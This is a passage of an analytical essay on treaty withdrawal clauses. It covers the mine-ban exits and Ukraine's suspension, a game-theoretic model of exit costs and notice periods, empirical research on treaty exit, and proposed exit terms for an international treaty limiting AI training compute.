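The available evidence included the Russian minefields that, as Pihlak notes, slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. But those fields also contained anti-tank mines, which the convention does not ban, so it is hard to tell from them how much anti-personnel mines add. A government with a real duty to explain itself fully would have had to address that question.

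The explanations may prove more useful for the promises they contain. Lithuania promised to fence, mark and monitor any minefields, record their locations, and start clearing them as soon as the fighting stops. It also listed the treaties that would still bind it, including a 1996 protocol that restricts how armies use mines. Such promises might be legally binding, as France's public promises to stop atmospheric nuclear tests were. If so, the requirement to explain a withdrawal has led to a kind of duty after exit that Article 20 does not mention.

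None of the five governments changed its decision during the six-month notice period. All had decided at home before giving notice, and the other parties had nothing to offer them. In 1993 the United States could give North Korea the talks it wanted, but parties such as Norway and Austria could not remove the threat from Russia, which does not belong to the convention. At the December meeting, Latvia (2025) called its decision difficult but stood by it, and Estonia (2025) stressed that it had followed the procedure in full. The Baltic withdrawals took effect three weeks after the meeting ended.

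The notice period also did little to delay the deployment of mines, because the departing states had few or none to deploy. Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028. The National reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026. Finland's breakout time is therefore years longer than the notice period. The earlier destruction of stockpiles, which the convention requires, has slowed the return of mines more than the exit terms have.

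### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine became a party in 2005 and announced in late June 2025 that it would withdraw. Russian forces have used mines on Ukrainian territory since 2014, and on a mass scale since the full invasion of 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when the country joined, that Russia had gained an "asymmetric advantage" because it was free to use mines, and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right of self-defense under the UN Charter (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

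Ukraine suspended the convention instead of withdrawing, because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. Parliament passed the law on July 15 and the president signed it the same day, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. Ukraine told the UN on July 18 that the suspension had begun the day before.

Ukraine's notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and gives no reason beyond a reference to the Vienna Convention. Ukraine thus avoided the required explanation, the six-month wait and the wartime rule, much as Russia had avoided inspections by suspending New START.

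Ukraine's law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Ukraine could not claim a material breach, because Russia had never joined the mine ban and so could not violate it.

Opponents of the suspension first cite the convention's text, in which parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines. They argue that the bar on leaving in wartime would be pointless if a state at war could suspend the same duties. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) adds that a suspension could amount to a reservation, which the convention forbids.

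They also object that Article 62 does not apply in armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch (2025) and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argue. This may be too categorical, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention provides only that the Convention's rules do not prejudge questions arising from an outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the matter to other law.

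The plea would probably fail even if Article 62 did apply. Article 62 requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and the drafters of the wartime rule plainly foresaw that a member might be at war. Everyone also knew in 2005 that Russia was outside the convention. Ukraine might reply that the drafters had ordinary wars in mind, not an invasion on this scale by a neighbor with huge stocks of mines. But Article 62 also requires the change to transform the duty itself, and the duty not to lay mines is the same as before, though far harder to keep.

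Self-defense is a better argument for Ukraine, though its notice to the UN didn't mention it. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty incompatible with its self-defense. But the Commission's commentary excluded treaties designed to apply in armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine would have to show that the mine ban is mainly an arms-control treaty, and the ban's rule on wartime withdrawal suggests that it was designed to apply in armed conflict.

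Other governments were slow to respond. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Statement Regarding Ukraine* (2025), the convention's president that year, a Japanese diplomat, at first promised only to "clarify the situation" with regard to Ukraine's special circumstances. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected formally on October 17, Norway three days later and Colombia in December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine, while New Zealand, France, Australia and Britain sent or issued statements. In all, ten of more than 160 governments responded in these ways, and many of the rest were supporting Ukraine against Russia.

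The parties went further at their December meeting, affirming that no state may suspend the convention or its duties under it. They also urged Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage with them. *States Parties Affirm*, an article by the demining organization Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), describes the meeting's "challenging negotiations". NPA had warned that accepting the suspension would give states a way around every disarmament treaty. Ukraine did not attend, as ICBL complained in its *Statement on Compliance* (2025).

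The parties to the CFE Treaty never issued a joint finding like this one about Russia's suspension, and for years Russia could have blocked one in their consultative group. But the finding about Ukraine carried no penalty, and Ukraine's conduct has not changed. It has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch, and The National mentions 3D-printed mines and others dropped from drones. In 2025 Ukraine received 28% of the world's funding for mine clearance. Cutting that money would have punished Ukrainian civilians for their government's decision, so donors had no easy way to impose a penalty for exit.

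In December 2026 Ukraine still regarded the treaty as suspended for the rest of the war, while Canada and the UN maintained that this was impossible, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

### Whether the wartime rule is worth its cost

The wartime rule has held legally, since no court or meeting of the parties has accepted that Ukraine is free of the ban, but it has not stopped Ukraine from laying mines. Ukraine had apparently broken the ban even before the suspension, since Pihlak mentions allegations that Ukrainian forces had already mined the area around Izium.

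Supporters of the rule can still point out that it keeps Ukraine in the convention, which it could otherwise have left lawfully by early 2026. Ukraine's duty to clear mined land and destroy its stocks therefore continues, and after the war it can return to compliance without a new ratification. A state that knows it will have to account for each minefield also has a reason to keep maps, though none of this helps civilians injured by mines in the meantime.

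Critics answer that the rule leaves an invaded country with a handicap that its attacker does not share, so governments that expect an invasion will refuse to join. This fits the general theory that easier exit attracts more members, but there is little evidence for it. Estonia helped negotiate the cluster munitions convention but did not join. Pihlak attributes this to Estonia's security situation, which Russia's attack on Georgia in August 2008 made worse. Estonia might have stayed out no matter how easy it was to leave, because a state that thinks it needs a weapon has reason enough to avoid a ban on it.

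Lebanon is a counterexample. Since the early 2000s it had cited its security situation as an obstacle to joining the mine ban, but it joined on May 1, 2026, during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Lebanon gave up little by joining. It says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and at the end of 2024 it still had almost 16 square kilometers of mined land to clear. A country that planned to defend a long land border with mines would face a harder choice.

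The rule's effect on existing members is probably a more serious problem. A government that fears an invasion does better to leave before the danger is certain, because if war comes before the six months are over, it can't leave. None of the five gave this as a reason, and they would probably have left under looser terms too. But they all left while at peace, with Ukraine nearby as an example of a state that had waited too long. Under a clause that allowed withdrawal in wartime, they could have stayed in the convention and left if Russia attacked, although they would then have started the war without any mines to lay.

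An exemption for victims of aggression would address Ukraine's complaint, but somebody would have to decide who the victim was. Almost every government at war claims to be defending itself, and Russia can veto any Security Council finding. Each state would therefore decide for itself, so the wartime rule would be about as easy to escape as the standard clause.

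## How vague exit wording affects commitment

A right to leave makes a treaty safer to join, because a government that misjudges the future can get out, but it also makes the treaty harder to rely on, because the government's partners can get out too. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes the trade-off this creates for drafters. Before ratification, an easy exit brings in more governments and lets them promise more. Once the treaty is in force, it tempts members to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this put less effort into complying themselves.

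The standard clause adds a vague condition for withdrawal, and the departing state judges for itself whether that condition is met. Whether such a condition strengthens a commitment depends on how serious the consequences of leaving are and who suffers them.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a treaty that limits a weapon. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. For simplicity, only A might later leave. Compliance is worth 10 to each state, compared with having no treaty. There is a 10% chance of an emergency in which A would lose 150 by staying but return to zero by leaving. There is a 27% chance that A faces no threat but is tempted to leave, because leaving is worth 20 to it and staying is worth only 10. In the remaining 63% of cases, A has no reason to leave. If A leaves without warning, B loses 40.

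Suppose the treaty allows no exit and A would keep its word. A gets 10 in 90% of cases and loses 150 in the other 10%, so its expected payoff is 9 − 15 = −6 and it will not join.

With free exit, A leaves in an emergency and also when tempted. A expects 11.7, so it would join. But B gets 10 only 63% of the time and loses 40 the other 37%, so it expects 6.3 − 14.8 = −8.5 and will not join.

Now suppose that leaving reduces A's payoff by 12, through lost trade, sanctions or a damaged reputation. When tempted, A would get 20 − 12 = 8 by leaving and 10 by staying, so it stays. In an emergency it still leaves, because losing 12 is far better than losing 150. A's expected payoff is 9 − 1.2 = 7.8 and B's is 9 − 4 = 5, so both join.

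Any exit penalty between 10 and 90 would work, not only 12. Below 10, it deters nothing. At 8, for example, A would still leave when tempted, and B would still expect −8.5. Above 90, A expects to lose by joining. A small penalty can be worse than none, because it reduces A's payoff without making B more secure.

### What notice does and what justification does

Advance notice reduces the harm to B when A exits. If a warning lets B prepare and cuts B's loss from 40 to 10, B's expected payoff is 6.3 − 3.7 = 2.6, even if A can exit freely. A leaves as often as before, and nobody has to judge A's reasons for leaving.

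| Arrangement | A expects | B expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | −6 | 10 | A refuses |
| Free exit, no warning | 11.7 | −8.5 | B refuses |
| Exit cost of 12, no warning | 7.8 | 5 | Both join |
| Free exit after notice | 11.7, less the cost of waiting | 2.6 | Both join |
| Exit cost of 12 after notice | 7.8, less the cost of waiting | 8 | Both join |

Waiting harms A if an emergency arises and the treaty still binds it during the notice period. If that loss is 30, A's expected value falls by 3, which it can easily bear. If the notice period lasts as long as the emergency, A is effectively left without an exit, as Ukraine was under the mine ban's wartime rule. Notice also helps only if B can use the time. It did little in 2003, when North Korea had expelled the inspectors before announcing its exit.

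Notice can sometimes deter an exit too, because part of A's gain from leaving may come from catching B unprepared. If a warning reduces A's gain of 20 by more than 10, a tempted A will stay.

A notice period also weakens threats to leave. Without notice, B is 50 better off if A stays than if A leaves (10 instead of −40), so A can demand a great deal for staying, even in a year when it has no wish to leave. With notice, the difference is only 20. But the notice period also gives the departing state a deadline to bargain with, and Helfer points out that governments use it that way. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which covers airlines' liability to passengers, and withdrew the notice after getting the changes it wanted.

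The American notice of withdrawal from the International Labour Organization (ILO) is another case wrongly cited as a success of this kind. The United States left in 1977 and returned in 1980, but Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, writes that it stayed because the ILO changed its policies during the two-year notice period. Helfer's 2005 article correctly treats the case as an exit followed by a return.

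Justification, meaning a duty to give reasons that others can assess, can help only by changing the consequences A faces for leaving. It does not reduce B's loss. For it to work, A's explanation must help other governments tell an emergency from a pretext, and they must then penalize A only if it was a pretext.

In the example, perfect judgment of this kind would add little. Other governments would spare A the exit cost of 12 in an emergency, so A would expect 9 instead of 7.8, and B would still expect 5. Such judgment matters much more when the temptation is large. Suppose a tempted A gets 110 from leaving instead of 20. The exit cost must now be more than 100 to deter it. But if A also bears that cost in an emergency, it expects less than 9 − 10 = −1 and refuses to join. No single exit cost works for both situations, but both states would join if other governments could spare A the cost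 in an emergency.

They can rescue the agreement with only a rough ability to recognize pretexts. Suppose they impose a penalty of 130 after 80% of pretexts but also, by mistake, after 40% of real emergencies. When A is tempted to withdraw, it expects a penalty of 104, so withdrawing would get it 6, and it stays. In an emergency A expects a penalty of 52, so overall it expects 9 − 5.2 = 3.8 from the treaty, and B expects 5.

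### Where the vagueness matters

The standard clause makes it hard for other governments to tell, even roughly, whether a withdrawing state is in real danger or using a pretext. In both cases, the state can write that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. If other governments can't distinguish the two cases, any response they make to withdrawal will affect both kinds of state alike.

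In the example with an exit penalty of 12, A stays when tempted to leave, so it exits only in emergencies and is penalized only when it is in real trouble. Other governments that understood this would be inclined to forgive A. But if A expected forgiveness, it would also leave when tempted. A penalty that other states have to choose to impose is therefore less dependable than one that follows automatically.

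Many trade agreements partly solve this problem with an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend a particular duty while staying in the treaty. Under the world trade rules, Helfer notes, a member that uses the escape clause must compensate the countries it hurts or accept equivalent retaliation. It must also show that imports have seriously injured a domestic industry, or threaten to, and other members can challenge that finding. Having to compensate others or accept retaliation discourages pretexts even when outsiders find the facts hard to judge. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) analyzes the underlying problem, which is that each government knows how much political pressure it is under, the others don't, and no outside authority enforces the deal. If A in the example paid its 12 to B as compensation,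 B would expect 6.2 instead of 5. It is harder to see what would compensate a state for a neighbor's new missiles, and none of the arms-control treaties with the standard clause requires compensation.

Outsiders may be unable to judge an exit because the wording is vague or because the facts are secret. Clinton's 1995 scenario for leaving the test ban was quite specific, but other governments could not have checked whether an American warhead type had become unreliable. By contrast, everyone can see that the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so if Iran gave notice, outsiders would know what had happened despite the vague clause. Tighter wording helps most when outsiders can also see the listed event, as with the nuclear explosions in the American and British draft of 1962.

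Tighter wording also has a drawback, because drafters will leave out some emergencies. Suppose the treaty listed the emergencies that justify leaving, let A leave without penalty in those, and effectively forbade every other exit. If the list missed half of the real emergencies, A's expected gain would be 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, barely enough to join. If it missed more than 60%, A would refuse. This is the strongest argument for the vague clause, and it resembles Rusk's argument to senators that both sides wanted flexibility. But it assumes that A would obey the treaty in an unlisted emergency. A government facing a loss of 150 would probably break the treaty instead, as Gromyko implied when he said that a state compelled to leave would do so anyway. Other states would then use the list to decide whether to call its conduct a withdrawal or a violation.

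That difference can still matter. Helfer argues that a state which follows the exit procedure shows "a real (if somewhat backhanded) respect for international rules", since it could often have cheated in secret. On this view, a lawful exit should do little harm to a state's reputation unless the state leaves to keep benefits it has already received or leaves habitually. The argument also suggests that the vague clause can be useful, because making almost any exit lawful gives a government less reason to hide what it is doing. B is better off with a public notice than with a secret violation, from which it loses 40.

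### How often states leave

States leave treaties far less often than they join them, but withdrawals are still common. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left some multilateral treaty about once every ten days. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements. States had left only 191, or 3.5%, of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war.

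Many of these exits have little to do with broken commitments. Some treaties require a state that ratifies a newer version to leave the old one, and foreign ministries sometimes clear out agreements that nobody uses. The count also excludes what matters most for arms control: treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty, threats to leave, and notices that governments revoked before they took effect. If a state stays because of a deal reached during the notice period, the database doesn't record it.

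Most treaties have exit clauses, though estimates depend on the sample. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, reports that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 142 agreements picked at random from the UN's collection and found an exit clause in 60%. Nearly all the human rights agreements in the sample had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The security category includes a good deal besides arms control. An older survey that Helfer cites, of treaties registered from 1967 to 1971, found exit clauses in about 90%.

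Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, used a larger random sample of 234 agreements, of which 70% had withdrawal provisions and 19% had escape clauses. Only 13 agreements were meant to last indefinitely and had neither. Governments thus rarely make an indefinite promise with no way out, which fits the example, where A refuses a treaty without an exit. Because withdrawal provisions are much more common than escape clauses, a state in temporary difficulty can usually leave an agreement but can't usually pause its obligations. In the arms-control suspensions since 2007, governments used general treaty law to improvise a way to pause.

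Most exit clauses require notice, usually six or twelve months, and very few require reasons. Helfer describes the typical notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date. Arms-control treaties are the main exception in requiring reasons, but many of them require less notice than other treaties usually do. By the logic of the example, this is backwards, because notice protects B whatever A's motives are, while a statement of reasons helps only if other governments can judge it and are willing to respond. The drafters' choice makes more sense if they worried mainly about being trapped themselves.

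### Whether drafters design for the trade-off

If negotiators reasoned as in the example, they would require longer notice where members have more to gain by defecting. Koremenos and Nau called such situations enforcement problems and found that treaties with these problems tended to have longer notice periods. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) reports that the comparison covered 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. Those 86 are about 60% of the 142 agreements in the sample, so they were presumably the ones with exit clauses.

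In the later study, Koremenos examined a different problem, which is that some governments cannot be sure that they, or their successors, will still want to keep a promise that is in the country's long-term interest. Treaties that address this problem tend to have waiting periods, during which a new member cannot leave. Koremenos concludes that details like these prevent opportunism, and rejects the view that exit clauses merely soften a treaty.

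Investment treaties provide a much larger test within a single field. These treaties protect foreign companies from mistreatment by the host government, but a government that could leave quickly might attract investors, withdraw and then seize their assets. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit terms of 2,536 investment treaties and calculated how long each would bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying. When the country supplying the investment was a democracy, this period was longer the less democratic its partner was, but they found no such pattern when the supplier was an autocracy. They argue that democracies want to keep an easy exit for themselves because voters may demand new regulations, and that they give it up only when they distrust the other side.

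Drafters seem to weigh the need to bind a partner against their own wish to be able to leave, but they do so with fixed periods, which can be applied without judging anyone's motives. Many investment treaties go further and protect existing investments for ten years or more after a state withdraws. None of this is evidence that a vague condition like "supreme interests" keeps a state in a treaty.

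Another explanation for exit wording is that drafters copy it from earlier agreements. Peacock and colleagues cite studies, including Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), showing that earlier cooperation between the parties influences the design of a new agreement. In their own study of signatures, which used data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014, Peacock and colleagues found that a state was more likely to sign an agreement if it had signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. They suggest that the same experts advise on successive treaties and approve familiar clauses because doing so confirms their earlier advice or feels right.

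Governments have had sixty years to get used to the standard clause. If they accept it out of habit, its survival is weak evidence that it works. Familiar wording may still help a treaty by giving negotiators one less thing to argue about, but a well-designed clause would have the same advantage once they were used to it.

### Whether exit rights bring states in

Peacock and colleagues also found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements with longer notice periods. This supports the idea that notice reassures the state in B's position, and that governments don't simply prefer the easiest exit. But few of the agreements had long notice periods, and those that did may have attracted signatures for other reasons. Environmental treaties are also a special case, because a country that leaves still benefits from the cleaner air that the others pay for.

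Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, find a similar pattern in international organizations created between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where every member has a veto, because a state that others can outvote has more need of a way out. In their mathematical model, the stronger members anticipate that the weaker ones might leave and so treat them better, without anyone having to threaten to leave. They warn against concluding from the absence of threats that an unused exit clause has no effect.

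The withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban may have reassured governments enough to join, even though no government is known to have used it.

In the screening effect that Helfer describes, states that already expect to leave are less likely to join a treaty with a strict exit clause. Its members would therefore stay longer than those of a lenient treaty even if the clause never stopped anyone from leaving. To separate this screening effect from the clause's effect on members, a researcher would need to compare similar states whose exit terms differ for reasons unrelated to their intentions, but treaties rarely provide such cases.

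### What leaving costs

The example assumes that leaving a treaty harms the state that leaves, and there is some evidence that it does. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, examined the multilateral treaties in the UN's collection from 1945 to 2010 and identified 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed bound. Schmidt analyzed only the 222 first exits, to exclude states that had followed an earlier one. Schmidt compared how often other states ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left, and tested whether this changed more among members of the abandoned treaty than among outsiders.

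After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. States outside the treaty showed no similar reaction, although they also knew about the exit. This counts against the usual theory of reputation, in which every government that learns of an exit becomes warier of the state's promises. Schmidt's explanation is that leaving damages relations with the governments it directly affects. The reaction was stronger when the exit got more public attention, and only exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation in other fields.

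A 7.9% drop is noticeable but modest, and probably small compared with what a government expects to gain from a decisive weapon. It is also an average over many kinds of treaties, excluding those between two parties. Leaving a two-party treaty has a further disadvantage, because it also frees the rival from its limits. After the ABM Treaty ended, Russia was as free as the United States to build missile defenses. This disadvantage is much smaller for a state that leaves a treaty with 190 members, since most of the others will keep their limits.

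In Schmidt's account, the size of the penalty for leaving depends on how prominent the exit was and how much it harmed the other members. The departing state's reasons play no part in the explanation. France's NATO partners had long known that it meant to leave their agreement on the status of allied forces, but they were still angry when it left in 1966 and looked for ways to punish it. This is roughly what the example predicts when others cannot or do not distinguish justified exits from unjustified ones. It isn't proof, because the comparison did not sort exits by how good the reasons were.

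### The view that power and interest decide

Skeptics think this gives too much credit to wording. In their view, states join treaties that suit them and leave when their interests or power change, and the exit clause only sets the procedure for leaving. Schmidt associates this position with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, and with Goldsmith and Posner, and draws two predictions from it. Cooperation should deteriorate before an exit, because interests or power have already changed, and the exit itself should have no further effect.

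There is good evidence that states' preferences strongly affect whether they leave a treaty. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington dissertation, studied early ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them. States with stronger rights for women and workers were more likely to leave. Their governments had come to disagree with what the conventions required, so they were hardly the opportunists that strict exit clauses are meant to stop. Among arms-control treaties, Russia's invasion of Ukraine can explain why five members left the mine ban in quick succession after so long without a withdrawal, while the treaty's exit terms can't.

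Schmidt tries to answer the skeptics by comparing a country's agreements with members of the treaty it left and its agreements with outsiders. If the country were losing interest in treaties generally, both should decline together. This answers the skeptics only partly, because a country can also lose interest in agreements with particular partners. France in 1966 wanted more independence from NATO, so it might have concluded fewer agreements with NATO members even without the withdrawal. The study would then attribute to the exit a decline that French policy caused.

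None of these studies compares a vague exit condition with a precise one. Such a comparison would be nearly impossible for arms control because almost every treaty has the same condition. The Open Skies and mine ban treaties are exceptions, but governments left them over Russian conduct, much as they left treaties that allow withdrawal only after extraordinary events. There are too few cases to tell whether the words "supreme interests" ever kept a state from leaving.

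The effect of wording is easier to see in the timing of withdrawals. President Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The agreement barred exits for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. The administration could have left sooner by withdrawing from the 1992 climate convention, which would have ended membership in both, but it did not. Joe Biden rejoined, and Huikuri and Shim calculate that the country was out for 107 days. The United States returned because the president changed, but without the exit clause's delay it would have been out for several years. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, and the United States was out a year later.

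## Two proposed exit clauses for a treaty limiting AI development

No treaty limits AI development yet, but researchers have proposed several. Most of them aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, by restricting the computing power that developers use to train new models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contains a complete draft. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Members would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of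 Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

Exit is a particular worry under such a treaty because members would keep most of what they need to break it. They could still run existing AI models on large numbers of chips, which can also train new models. One H100 chip performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would need about 23,000 days to reach the limit. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the data center Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. A site of that size could pass the limit in under six hours. Building superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but a state could do what the treaty forbids on the day it left. Its rivals might then leave too for fear of falling behind.

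### The MIRI draft: twelve months and no chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft copies the standard clause almost word for word, including its self-judging condition. A departing state must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the inspections. The article doesn't require a statement of reasons, which the 1963 treaty also didn't require but later copies of the clause did.

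The clause places new obligations on the state during those twelve months. The state must help inspectors certify that after leaving it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". (Post-training is further training that refines a model.) It must also either send all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China.

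A state that has left also remains subject to what Article XII calls "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Members should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. They must publicly state what they are attacking and when they will stop, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterward.

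Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the wording and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a precedent for the length of notice. The Outer Space Treaty is a loose precedent because a state can leave it without claiming an emergency, so waiting a year does the state little harm. They acknowledge that they found no ready precedent in existing withdrawal clauses for the duty to disarm. The closest idea is the European Union's 2005 proposal that states leaving the NPT give up imported nuclear goods. Governments never made that proposal binding, and it was narrower than the MIRI draft, which also covers what a state has built for itself.

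Their precedent for acting against a former member is the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea. But a group of treaty members lacks the Council's authority over states outside the group. Under the UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, states may use force only with the Council's authorization or in self-defense. According to Article XII, self-defense may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence threatens everyone. This stretches self-defense at least as far as the 2025 strikes on Iran did, since a data center is even further from an armed attack than a uranium-enrichment plant.

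The best defense of the draft is that a state that joined would have agreed to remain subject to Article XII after leaving. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide for duties after exit. This consent would probably justify sanctions, and perhaps the seizure of chips. It is much more doubtful that consent could justify bombing, because the ban on aggression is widely considered a peremptory norm, which no treaty can set aside.

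MIRI's *Summary* presents an orderly exit as one of the draft's ways of avoiding war. The website If Anyone Builds It, for a 2025 book that argues for stopping superintelligence, has a parallel version of the treaty with the same exit terms. When a reader in an online discussion called the terms undercooked and asked what superpower would accept such an agreement, Scher replied that they would need a lot of negotiation and, citing a lack of expertise, expressed little confidence in the particulars. Scher added that leaving would not be very attractive anyway, because members would have access to chips and outsiders would either go without or risk having their AI projects disrupted.

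### Finke's proposal: four months in a five-year agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper for a workshop in Seoul, starts from a different danger. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined a treaty limiting the computing power used in training, while some much weaker states have not. One of these states then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data center for them. Members need to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead of that state.

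The notice period therefore depends on how fast the outsider can build. According to the Epoch AI data that Finke uses, the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four months. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most treaties require. It falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared.

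Four months is a cautious figure, because most large sites take much longer to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. But Finke's calculation leaves no time for members to discover the site and decide what to do. A member would have to give notice on the day construction began to be free when the outsider's data center opened. Finke presumably relies on members' existing lead to cover the time they would need.

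The calculation also depends on how low the treaty sets its limit. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. An outsider could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a little over three weeks with only about 1,000 H100s, housed in an existing building. No workable notice period is that short. But that outsider would not be about to overtake the United States or China, so passing the treaty's limit is a poor measure of when members need to leave.

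Finke also acknowledges assuming that members can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up and that construction won't get faster. If members could track most of the world's chips, as they are meant to under the MIRI draft, they would have advance warning of a build-up and could accept a longer notice period.

Besides the withdrawal clause, Finke's plan includes a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that regretted joining would therefore have to wait at most five years to leave, unless it agreed to an extension.

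Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The paper cites disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which nobody could leave before the end of 1936. The naval treaty fits a five-year agreement quite well, though naval powers had less reason than AI developers to fear a sudden change in the technology.

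Without a clause, a member facing an unexpected rival would have to rely on general treaty law. Finke thinks the rise of a capable outsider is among the events more likely to count as a fundamental change of circumstances. But that plea fails if the parties foresaw the change. If members left out the clause because they had considered outsiders and judged them harmless, they would struggle to argue that the change was unforeseen. The plea would be stronger if the outsider had built its AI by a method nobody had thought of.

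### How long the notice should be

A twelve-month notice period protects the members that stay, because it gives them time to respond before the departing state is free of the treaty's limits, while a four-month period protects a member that wants to leave because of a threat from outside the treaty. Each extra month of notice gives the outsider more time to advance its AI while that member is still bound by the limits.

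An example shows how much the length of the notice period matters. Suppose a member gives notice on January 1, 2030, and needs five months to prepare for a large training run, about the time Epoch AI assumes between finishing a data center's roof and starting operations. The other members need one month to decide and then the same five months to prepare. If they may start preparing as soon as they decide, they would be ready to restart training on July 1. The example also assumes that the treaty releases them on the day the first state leaves.

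With three months' notice, the departing state is free of the treaty on April 1. If it is allowed to prepare during the notice period, it can start training on June 1, a month before the other states. If it can't prepare until it has left, it can't start until September 1, two months after them. With twelve months' notice and preparation allowed, all the states are ready by the time the treaty releases them on January 1, 2031, so they start together. If the departing state isn't allowed to prepare during those twelve months, it starts five months after the others.

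Suppose instead that the threat comes from a state outside the treaty. That state starts building a data center on January 1, 2030, and finishes on May 1, matching the fastest build on record. A member detects the construction, gives notice of withdrawal on February 1, and also needs five months to prepare. The table shows when each threatened party could start training and when the state it fears could.

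| Notice period | Remaining members, if the departing state may prepare | Remaining members, if it may not prepare | Member facing an outsider, if it may prepare | Member facing an outsider, if it may not prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 4 months | 1 month behind | 3 months ahead | 2 months behind | 6 months behind |
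| 12 months | Level | 5 months ahead | 9 months behind | 14 months behind |

A ban on preparing during the notice period benefits the remaining members more than a long notice period does. They are better off with three months' notice and the ban than with twelve months' notice and no ban, because a departing state that can prepare during the notice period loses nothing in the first five months.

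As a general rule, notice should last at least as long as the remaining members need to restart training. In this example, they need only six months to decide and prepare, so longer notice does not help them, with or without the ban. A twelve-month period therefore needs another justification. The MIRI draft has one, since dismantling or exporting a country's data centers could easily take a year, and governments might also want the time to negotiate.

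A ban on preparing would be hard to check, because the same chips can serve customers one month and train a model the next, and inspectors could hardly tell whether engineers were planning a training run. Removing the chips has the same purpose and is far easier to verify, which is a good argument for the MIRI draft's approach. But the ban on preparing is also the restriction that most hurts a member facing a country outside the treaty. With twelve months' notice and no preparation, that member would start more than a year late, and if it has given up its chips, it may not be able to start at all.

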